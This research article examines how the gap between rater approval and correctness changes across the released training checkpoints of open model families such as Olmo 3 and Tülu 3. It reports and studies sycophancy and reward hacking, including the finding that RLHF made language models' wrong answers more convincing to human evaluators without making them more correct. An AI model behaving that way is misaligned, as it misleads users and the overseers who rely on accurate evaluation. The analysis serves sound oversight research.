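# Measuring the gap between approval and correctness in open model families that release their training checkpoints

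## Approval, correctness and why saved checkpoints help

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). To turn such a model into an assistant, developers train it partly on judgments of its answers. A person, or another model standing in for a person, scores a response or picks the better of two, and training makes the favoured kind of response more common. This method suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. But judges can only reward what they can see, and a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

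*Approval* is the share of a model's answers that a judge accepts as correct or prefers. *Correctness* is the share that match a verified answer or pass a full test. The *approval–correctness gap* is approval minus correctness on the same set of answers. If the gap widens during training, approval has risen relative to correctness.

Outsiders can rarely watch this happen. Most developers offer a finished model through an interface, or release it as *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the final weights. A few also publish *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training, along with the training data for each stage. The best-known examples are the Olmo and Tülu families from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Researchers can use these checkpoints to ask a model the same questions before and after each stage.

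### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training on people's judgments. In RLHF, a *reward* is a number that scores a response to a prompt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards.

The *oracle reward* represents what the developer actually wants, such as a program that works or an answer that is true. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. In practice, developers collect the *human reward*, which consists of ratings from people who have a few minutes per answer. These raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The *proxy reward* is cheaper still. People cannot rate every response a model produces during training, so developers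 usually fit a *reward model* to a collection of human preferences and use its scores instead.

Only the proxy acts on the model during training. Some of its flaws are harmless because people notice and reject the bad output. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser, trained on an automatic measure of word overlap, that scored well but produced barely readable summaries. Flaws that the proxy learns from the raters are worse. If a reward model picks up raters' weakness for confident rhetoric, it will favour rhetoric, and responses that exploit this will win over people too. Wen and colleagues reported this effect in an experiment with paid evaluators. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trace much of it to faults in the training set-up, though they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive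 to mislead.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when the reward favours agreeing with a user's false belief. In their idealised model of training, the probability of each response after training is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward higher reward. If the starting model agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its responses, every agreeing response scores one point above every correction, and β is 1, agreement rises to 54%. If corrections score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14%. If the starting model never agrees, no reward will make it start, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. On this account, optimisation amplifies a habit the model already had, which is one reason to examine the stages before preference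 training as well as preference training itself.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They took questions with verified answers, added a mistaken belief to each, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, the reward did not favour agreement, so training on it should have pushed the model toward correcting the user, or at least not away from it. Their theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

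### The arithmetic of the gap

Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, h the share of its correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of its wrong answers that raters approve. The last of these, f, is the *false positive rate*. Approved answers are either correct ones that raters recognised or wrong ones that got past them, so

approval = c·h + (1 − c)·f

and subtracting c gives

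gap = (1 − c)·f − c·(1 − h).

The first term counts wrong answers that raters accepted, and the second counts correct answers that they rejected. The gap is the difference between the two terms, and the raters' total error rate is their sum.

If a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, approval is 0.60 and the gap is 0.10. If further training makes the wrong answers more convincing without changing correctness, so that raters' approval rate for wrong answers, f, rises from 0.40 to 0.65, approval rises to 0.725 and the gap to 0.225. A developer who tracked only approval would record an improvement of 12.5 percentage points, even though the model was correct no more often than before.

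| Case | c | h | f | Approval | Gap | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.725 | +0.225 | 0.425 |
| Errors cancel | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Better model, same raters as at the start | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.76 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

The third row shows why the gap is not enough by itself. Raters there reject 40% of the correct answers and accept 40% of the wrong ones, yet the gap is exactly zero because these mistakes offset each other. In the first row, raters are better at recognising correct answers and their error rate is 0.30 instead of 0.40, but the gap is larger, at 0.10. Any report of the gap therefore needs to include the false positive rate.

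The gap may shrink between two checkpoints only because the model learned more. In the fourth row, the raters are exactly as easy to fool as in the first, but the model is right more often. The raters therefore have fewer wrong answers to accept and more correct ones to reject, and the gap turns negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the accuracy at which the gap changes sign for an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades answers in place of a person. In the notation used here, that accuracy is c = f / (f + 1 − h). For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates a model's accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above.

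The formula can also be solved for correctness. If h and f are known, c = (approval − f) / (h − f), a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating prevalence with an imperfect test. In principle, it recovers correctness from approval when only a small calibration set of answers has been checked. But the rates have to belong to the checkpoint under test. Applying h = 0.8 and f = 0.40 from the first row to the approval of 0.725 in the second gives an estimated correctness of 0.81, when the true figure is 0.50. A researcher who suspects that training has changed f has to measure it again at every stage.

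Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it gets wrong is not mistaken for a change in how convincing its errors are. This rate is better for comparisons, but the formula above needs the rate over all wrong answers. The formula also assumes that raters accept or reject each answer separately. When they choose the better of two responses, the result is a win rate. Win rates show which checkpoint people prefer, but a wrong response can win against a worse one, so subtracting correctness from a win rate gives a number with no clear meaning.

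### The stages of training

Judgments enter training only at some points. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the order below for Ai2's model family of that name, and most current developers follow a similar one.

*Pretraining* uses nearly all the training data. The model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, and nobody scores its output. The resulting model can continue a document but has learned little about acting as an assistant.

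*Mid-training* continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and general knowledge. For Olmo 3, this mix is 100 billion tokens. Ai2 included instructions and worked reasoning in it to prepare for the later stages, so a model can pick up some habits of an assistant before it is trained as one. A short extra training stage then teaches Olmo 3 to handle long documents. The result is the *base model*.

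*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the base model to imitate good responses to example prompts, still without a score. Somebody chose those responses, or chose the *teacher model* that wrote them, and if they flatter the user or sound more confident than they should, the model copies that too.

*Preference optimisation* is the stage that trains the model directly on comparisons between responses. Developers assemble pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, and train the model to favour the chosen kind. Olmo and Tülu use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does this without a separate reward model. The preferences need not come from people. For Olmo 3, a language model judged some of the pairs, and others came from *delta learning*, in which a stronger model writes the chosen response and a weaker model writes the rejected one.

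*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) comes last. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Here the proxy reward should be close to the oracle reward, and Shapira and colleagues treat any remaining bias in such a setting as a fault in how the developer specified the check. Despite the name, the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning data also include prompts from domains that no program can verify.

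### What consecutive checkpoints show

Two finished models from different developers differ in their pretraining text, size, example responses and preference data. If raters over-approve one more than the other, the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. Two consecutive checkpoints of one model differ only by the training stage between them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) test three model families with released checkpoints stage by stage. They point out that neither their analysis of behaviour nor their analysis of training data would be possible with the final weights alone.

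Using the same questions at every checkpoint reveals changes that averages hide. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after a training stage. Comparing its answers question by question may show that it lost ten correct answers and gained ten others, leaving 40 questions that it got wrong both times. If raters approved 16 of the 40 wrong answers before the stage and 26 after it, the false positive rate on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.65, and neither easier questions nor a change in which questions it got wrong can explain the rise. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) use the same method for a related problem in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, scoring every checkpoint on identical questions with identical wording and order of options.

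Closely related models are a poor substitute for a model's own earlier checkpoints. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 *lineages*, each the chain of checkpoints from one base model to one released model, and tried to predict which questions would make the released model give in to pressure from a user. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the prediction error left after accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure. Using a model trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. Models with the same base and similar average scores can fail on quite different questions.

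Comparing checkpoints can show the stage in which a change happened but not what caused it, because each stage combines its own data, training objective and length. If the developer has also published the data, researchers can rerun a stage on separate portions of its data to see which portion mattered. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) did this for the DPO stage of Olmo 3, after finding that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at that stage.

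The step from base model to SFT is the hardest to interpret. Base models do not reliably answer questions as an assistant would, and Yang and colleagues had to discard outputs in which a model went on to invent its own questions. In at least one test, they also gave base checkpoints a different prompt format from later ones, which may explain some of the difference at that step. Huang and Cai use the same plain User and Assistant lines for every checkpoint. This removes the difference in format, but it means they test the finished assistant in a format its users never see.

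### Sycophancy and raters' approval

Most studies of released lineages measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, rather than the approval–correctness gap. Huang and Cai list the eight closest checkpoint-by-checkpoint studies, including their own. Six deal with *deference* (moving toward an answer because the user or another source states it) or *capitulation* (dropping an answer already given because the user objects). One covers cognitive biases, and one tracks persona traits, including sycophancy, in the model's activations. None examines whether raters approve of the answers.

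Some of these studies use a judge, which can be mistaken for a measure of approval. Yang and colleagues have language models label whether a response abandoned a correct answer, sided with the user's opinion or validated the user's feelings, but not whether anyone would have been pleased with it. Yao and colleagues use no judge, since they take the probabilities that the model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question.

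Sycophancy can earn a model approval while making its answers less correct, but other behaviors can do this too. For example, a model can make a wrong answer more convincing by fabricating a statistic when the user has expressed no view, without changing any sycophancy score. Sycophancy also doesn't always earn approval. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models did not prefer agreement, so a model that gave in to the user there would have gained nothing. Some sycophancy tests use political or philosophical opinions, which have no verified answer, so they can't be used to measure the gap between approval and correctness.

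If s is the share of wrong answers that are sycophantic, the false positive rate f is s times the approval rate of sycophantic errors, plus (1 − s) times the approval rate of other errors. Suppose training doubles s from 0.2 to 0.4. If raters approve 40% of both kinds of error, f stays at 0.40. If they approve 70% of the sycophantic errors and 40% of the others, f rises from 0.46 to 0.52, and the gap grows by 0.03 for a model that is right half the time. A sycophancy study can estimate s, at least under the kind of pressure it applies, but it needs raters to determine which of these two cases holds.

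The answer may also depend on who the raters are. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement gets higher ratings when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses than when somebody else does, because the prompt's writer may share the mistake in the question. They have not tested this.

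## What the open model families publish

Seven recent families publish their checkpoints and training data to varying degrees. In the table, B and M stand for billions and millions of *parameters*, a model's adjustable numbers, and *post-training* means every training stage after the base model.

| Family | Developer and date | Sizes | Public checkpoints | Public training data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
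| OLMo 2 | Ai2, November 2024 | 7B and 13B, later 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final | All stages | Reinforcement learning leaves out code and general chat |
| Tülu 3 | Ai2, November 2024 | 8B and 70B, later 405B | SFT, DPO, final | Post-training only | Starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are closed |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, July 2025 | 3B | Pretraining steps and later stages | All stages | No reinforcement learning stage |
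| Apertus | Swiss AI, September 2025 | 8B and 70B | Pretraining steps, base, final | Pretraining and post-training | Weak at mathematics |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Ai2, November and December 2025 | 7B and 32B | Pretraining steps, then SFT, DPO and final for each main route | All stages | Teacher and judge models have undisclosed training data |
| K2 Horizon | IFM, September 2026 | Six, from 0.9B to 375B | Varies by model | Out or promised, depending on the model | At launch the 32B model was unfinished and the 36B had only its final checkpoint |
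| Olmicro | Ai2, November 2026 | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B | 1,707 steps across pretraining, mid-training and long-context training | All stages | Base models only |

Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 7B DPO Preview* lists four checkpoints for each of the 7B and 13B sizes: the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and RLVR. It also lists a reward model that Ai2 trained, which outsiders can use as a proxy to score answers from any checkpoint. *Tulu 3* (2024) covers only post-training. If its Llama base model already tends to flatter users, a researcher can measure that tendency but can't search the pretraining text for its source.

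SmolLM3 went through SFT and preference training but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, no reinforcement learning. Apertus, from a Swiss public research initiative, is useful mainly for studying the period before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues tested its 70B base model after 12, 13.5 and 15 trillion tokens of training. The finished 70B assistant solves only 36% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 96% for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Raters would have plenty of its wrong answers to judge, but the results would be a poor guide to models that are usually right.

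K2 Horizon's release status is the hardest to pin down. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi launched it on 3 September 2026. Middle East AI News described all six models as fully open, and CNA reported that the release included intermediate checkpoints. IFM makes narrower claims on the pages for individual models. *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists intermediate checkpoints as available. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* says the download is a model from the first stage of the final training, with the finished weights and intermediate checkpoints still to come. *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* offers the final weights but lists the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code as future releases. At launch, outsiders therefore could not compare training stages for the 32B or 36B model.

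The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes IFM's previous fully open model, a 70-billion-parameter model that IFM turned into an assistant with what the K2 Team calls simple supervised fine-tuning. IFM did not train it directly on comparisons between responses, so it could serve as a control for families that have a preference stage.

Olmicro has the densest set of checkpoints but no assistant model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five model sizes trained with a shared recipe, with weights saved every 1,000 training steps, or every 5,000 during long-context training of the four smaller models. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, so a university group could repeat it with altered data. Researchers can use the suite to test whether a tendency to agree with the prompt appears during pretraining and how it changes with model size. To study preference training,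 they have to do the SFT and DPO themselves. Most of Olmicro's layers also use a recurrent design instead of the standard transformer used in the other Ai2 families, so results are less certain to carry over.

### Olmo 3: three routes from one base

Olmo 3 has the most complete record of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues released the models on 20 November 2025 and updated several of them as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December. Ai2 trained the base model further in three ways.

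The *Think* route produces models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For the 7B model, SFT uses about 2.27 million examples. Two reasoning models from other developers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses. Ai2 checked some of these responses automatically. It kept instruction-following responses only if they met the stated constraints, and it ran much of the code against tests that GPT-4.1 had written. It had no equivalent test for general chat. DPO then uses 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning uses about 105,000 prompts. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Ai2 extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

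The *Instruct* route produces models that answer directly and briefly. It has the same three stages, but its SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. Ai2 found that this raised an early 7B model's average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. The Instruct checkpoints are therefore, in order, base, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and the final model. A researcher who compares the base with Instruct SFT measures the combined effect of two rounds of fine-tuning, and needs the Think SFT checkpoint to separate them.

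The *RL-Zero* route, used only at 7B, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ai2 ran it separately on mathematics, code and instruction following, and once on a mix of these with general chat. The mathematics run uses 13,300 problems whose answers a program can check. Its training after the base model involves no judge or preferred responses, so researchers could use it to test whether wrong answers become more convincing even when only correctness is rewarded.

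Ai2 labels the base checkpoints by stage and step, for example stage 1, step 10,000, and also publishes numbered steps from within post-training. These checkpoints can show whether a change came early or late in a stage. However, some neighbouring checkpoints do not come from a single training run. For the 32B base model, Ai2 averaged two mid-training runs and later averaged the last three checkpoints from long-context training. The Think SFT model is a weighted average of two versions trained with different learning rates. A change at one of these points may come partly from the averaging.

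Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO* names the Think preference data in its header and lists both the Think and Instruct sets further down, but Ettinger and colleagues describe a separate Instruct set. Anyone rerunning the DPO stage should confirm which preference pairs the checkpoint was trained on.

Ettinger and colleagues also publish scores at each stage, including AlpacaEval, the rate at which an LLM judge prefers a model's response to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The table shows AlpacaEval alongside three tests with verified answers for the 32B Instruct model.

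| Test | What it measures | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | LLM judge's preference | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

At the DPO stage, the model's AlpacaEval win rate, which measures a judge's preference, rose by 27.5 points, while its MMLU and PopQA scores rose by 2.9 and 4.8. At the next stage, the win rate fell by 9.9 points although mathematics scores kept improving. These changes suggest a gap between approval and correctness, but subtracting one score from another would not measure it, because the four tests use different prompts and AlpacaEval reports a win rate rather than an accuracy score.

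### Who decided which answer was better

In the recipes below, either a language model chose the better response in each preference pair, or the choice was based on which model wrote each response.

| Preference data | Who wrote the responses | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | A pool of 22 models | GPT-4o |
| OLMo 2 | A pool of models | GPT-4o |
| SmolLM3, reasoning pairs | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Nobody: the larger model's response wins by assumption |
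| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Nobody: same assumption |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, delta-learning pairs | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | Nobody: same assumption |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, judged pairs | A pool that always includes weaker models | GPT-4.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, multi-turn pairs | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | Nobody: same assumption |

Tülu 3 follows the UltraFeedback method. According to RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, several strong models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o judges the quality of the answers to produce preference pairs. Approval in this recipe is GPT-4o's opinion of a written answer. When GPT-4o can't tell that a fluent answer is wrong, the preference data ends up favoring that answer.

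Olmo 3's delta learning builds preference pairs without a judge. Ai2 generated one response to each prompt with Qwen3 32B and another with Qwen3 0.6B, two Alibaba models with about 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. Across ten benchmarks, the larger model averages 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1 when both reason before answering. The larger model's response is therefore better on average, but not necessarily in a particular pair. On MMLU, the larger model scores 88.8% and the smaller one 55.8%. If their mistakes were independent, the chosen answer would be wrong and the rejected one right in about 6% of pairs, and both would be wrong in about 5%. The smaller model probably succeeds mostly on questions that the larger one also answers correctly, which would lower the first figure and raise the second.

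When both answers are wrong, DPO still trains the model to prefer one of them. The model may learn to prefer clearer reasoning from such a pair, but it may also learn to prefer greater length, fluency or confidence. The filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe for the Think pairs remove unsuitable topics and responses in which a model identifies itself as another developer's product. They don't check whether the chosen answer is correct. The rejected responses aren't filtered this way, because Ai2 expected a bad response to be a useful contrast.

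Ai2 adopted delta learning because it improved the model when further imitation no longer did. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered a 7B development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO that paired the same responses with rejected ones from a smaller model raised it to 72.9. What the model learns depends on the rejected response as much as the chosen one, so a study of approval should examine how the two differ.

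The preference set for Olmo 3 Instruct has 259,922 entries. 10,000 are conversations with several turns, and the rest are delta-learning pairs and pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. Ai2 first tried to modernise the method from OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 by using a newer judge and newer models to write the responses. The development model's average score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old OLMo 2 data. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new models were all too good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They then made sure every prompt had responses from weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds together gave 60.4.

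For the multi-turn pairs, Ai2 extended single prompts from Tülu 3 into conversations, either by having a model write follow-up requests or by placing related questions before the original one. The chosen and rejected versions differ only in the final response. Because models wrote these conversations, they may contain few of the objections that real users make to correct answers, which are what matter for capitulation.

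In both kinds of single-turn pair, the chosen response tended to be longer. It was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn portions, which removed much of the length bias from the chat data. Ai2 accepted lower mathematics scores at the DPO stage in return for shorter answers. A bias toward confident or agreeable answers is harder to filter out than a bias toward length, which can be measured by counting tokens.

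The later reinforcement learning stage also uses a judge. About 20% of the prompts for the Think models and 29% of those for the Instruct models are general chat, and Qwen3 32B scores the responses to them between 0 and 1, using a reference answer for some prompts and none for open-ended ones. Qwen3 32B also wrote the chosen responses in the delta-learning pairs, so if it favours a certain tone, Olmo 3 could learn that tone from both the pairs and the scores. Ettinger and colleagues describe the Think and Instruct recipes as distilled from a variety of open and closed models, which limits how "fully open" Olmo 3 is. Outsiders can read every response that the source models contributed, but not the data behind those models' own preferences.

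People affected the outcome in other ways. Real users wrote many of the prompts, and Ai2's staff chose among candidate checkpoints partly by trying them out, in what they call "vibe tests", where they almost always preferred shorter, more direct answers. For the Instruct models, they carried two DPO candidates forward to reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one with a slightly lower score that they liked better. This selection is a weak form of human approval, and Ai2 describes it only in general terms. If human raters' approval rises at Olmo 3's DPO stage, the rise would mostly reflect preferences that people happen to share with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B, rather than training on human ratings.

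### What public data let a researcher check

If a test question and its answer were in the training data, a model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve the problem. This is called *contamination*, and it distorts the approval–correctness gap as well as the benchmark score. In the earlier example, the model is right half the time and raters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so the gap is 0.10. Out of every 100 questions, the model gets 50 wrong. If a training stage leaks the answers to 20 of those 50, correctness rises to 0.70, approval rises to 0.68, and the gap falls to −0.02, even though the raters are as easy to fool as before and the model has only memorised some answers.

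A researcher who has the training data can search it for leaked test questions. Ettinger and colleagues used a method from Tülu 3 that takes every run of eight consecutive tokens in a test question and searches for it in the training data. If at least half of a question's runs appear in one training example, Ai2 removes that example. A 30-token question has 23 runs, so 12 are enough. The method also produces false matches, because many questions share stock phrases and mathematical text contains long strings of single symbols. Ai2 excluded both kinds of false match.

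Someone testing a released lineage would search the training data for the test questions and discard any that appear. Searching each stage separately also shows when a question leaked. A question that appears only in the DPO pairs can't have affected the SFT checkpoint, but it could explain a jump in correctness during DPO.

Overlap searches miss paraphrases and translations, and they can't detect what a teacher model memorised. The teacher Qwen3 32B may have been trained on a benchmark, and its responses could then pass on a memorised method without repeating the question. New questions are therefore the safest choice, and overlap searches are most useful for older tests that a researcher wants to keep for comparison.

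For Tülu 3, a researcher can search only the post-training data, because nobody outside Meta can search the Llama pretraining text. Ettinger and colleagues describe the same problem with reinforcement learning on Qwen base models. In some experiments, meaningless rewards improved benchmark scores as much as real ones, and one suspected explanation is that the base models had already seen the questions. For RL-Zero, Ai2 removed problems that appeared in its own pretraining and mid-training data, which only someone with access to that data can do.

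Public data can also help explain unwanted changes in a model's behaviour. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run and traced a decline in safety to individual preference examples. Goodfire then tested targeted changes intended to reduce the decline while keeping the model's other gains. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether particular preference examples make wrong answers more persuasive, once someone has measured that effect.

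### Llama: two checkpoints and several stages

For each size of Llama 3.1, Meta publishes a base version and a finished assistant, called Instruct, but not the checkpoints between them or the preference data.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested the base and Instruct versions at 70B and 405B on forecasting. They simulated 100 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend, and asked each model to forecast the later numbers. At the longest horizon, post-training made the forecasts worse, and error rose at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics at 70B and 63% at 405B. Error showed no comparable increase on 100 control series with linear growth. Testing both versions at both sizes separates the effect of model size from that of post-training. Merrill and colleagues point out that the difference between base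 and Instruct combines RLHF with the rest of post-training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

A study of rater approval would have the same limit. Suppose raters accept 40% of the base model's wrong answers and 60% of the Instruct model's. The 20-point rise could have come entirely from the example responses in SFT or entirely from preference training. SFT could also have raised the rate by 35 points and a later stage lowered it by 15. All three histories produce the same endpoints, but each would call for a different remedy.

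Olmo 3 is a real example of such a reversal. Between SFT and the final 32B Instruct model, the AlpacaEval score rose by 17.6 points. An outsider with only those two checkpoints would see a moderate gain and might credit part of it to reinforcement learning. But the DPO checkpoint, from before reinforcement learning began, scored much higher than the final model.

Tülu 3 can partly stand in for the missing Llama stages, because Ai2 built it on the same base and published its SFT and DPO checkpoints. But Ai2 used its own example responses and preference pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. Huang and Cai found that a model from the same base predicted far less about Tülu 3 than Tülu 3's own earlier checkpoint did, which is a reason not to treat Tülu 3's stages as interchangeable with Meta's. Tests on Tülu 3 can show what SFT and DPO can do to a Llama base, but not which of Meta's stages changed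 Llama 3.1 Instruct.

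## A human study before and after training on feedback

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. This requires showing people answers from before and after the training, and knowing independently which answers are right. They trained two small models themselves instead of using a released model family, kept checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and paid people to judge answers from both. The method of comparing approval with correctness across a training stage comes from their study.

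Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models become misleading even when a developer follows ordinary practice and does not intend it. They called this effect "unintended sophistry". In earlier studies of misleading models, researchers had provoked the behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or training it on malicious examples.

### Models, tasks and rewards

The team started with two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. For question answering, they fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 2 on 531 examples of an answer with a supporting argument. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder on 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained each model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that moves a model in small steps toward responses with a higher reward.

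The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct option. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

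The team tried two reward models for question answering. The *task-specific* one was trained on 8,525 human judgments of whether an answer, presented with an argument for it, was correct. The *general* one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two models' responses to their prompt and choose the better one.

No comparable collection of human verdicts existed for APPS, so the team simulated one. In a pilot, their evaluators checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that most of the starting model's attempts passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators'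 verdicts.

The simulation reasonably imitated a hurried reviewer, but it meant that no human preferences entered the programming model's training. Today that set-up would count as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using tests that cover too little, so the result is as much about incomplete tests as about human feedback.

### The evaluators and their working conditions

For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10, dropping those who submitted chatbot-written verdicts or careless tests. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the average person who rates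 chatbot responses online.

The team sampled 250 questions per dataset and had evaluators judge both checkpoints' answers. Evaluators did not know which checkpoint had written an answer, and none judged the same question twice. They had three minutes per argued answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes per program, with an interface for running their own tests.

Three minutes is too short to read a full QuALITY passage. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an evaluator could check the argument against only part of the text. Wen and colleagues chose limits in line with earlier studies, and they point out that people who rate chatbots online may spend only about a minute. But they did not vary the limit or the evaluators' skill, so the study does not show how far the false positive rates would fall if evaluators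 had time to read the whole passage.

Evaluators reported their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. The pay scheme for programming makes the confidence figures hard to interpret. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, an incorrect one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could therefore expect $5 for reporting full confidence, $3 for 75% and $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues designed the scheme to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The verdicts are more reliable, because evaluators always had the highest expected pay when they picked the side they thought likelier.

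### Approval rose and correctness did not

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, while approval rose in all of them.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
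| Programming, simulated reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The task-specific reward produced the smallest rise in approval and the largest rise in error. If correctness stayed level, approval changed by the growth in wrongly accepted answers minus the growth in wrongly rejected ones, and the error rate changed by their sum, so both growth figures can be calculated from the table. Under the task-specific reward, wrongly accepted answers grew by about 10.8 points as a share of all answers, and wrongly rejected ones grew by about 4.8, which held approval down. Under the general reward, wrongly accepted answers grew by 8.4 points and wrongly rejected ones fell by 1.0, and in programming nearly the whole change came from wrong programs that evaluators accepted.

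After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. Some of those errors may be "unsure" verdicts on correct answers, which the scoring rule counts as rejections.

The false positive rates rest on a fairly small set of questions. To compare the checkpoints at equal correctness, the team drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both got right or both got wrong, balancing the two cases, and reweighted the results to represent the full dataset. This gave about 100 questions that both checkpoints got wrong. With one independent verdict per answer, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. The rises of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points are too large to be sampling noise, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

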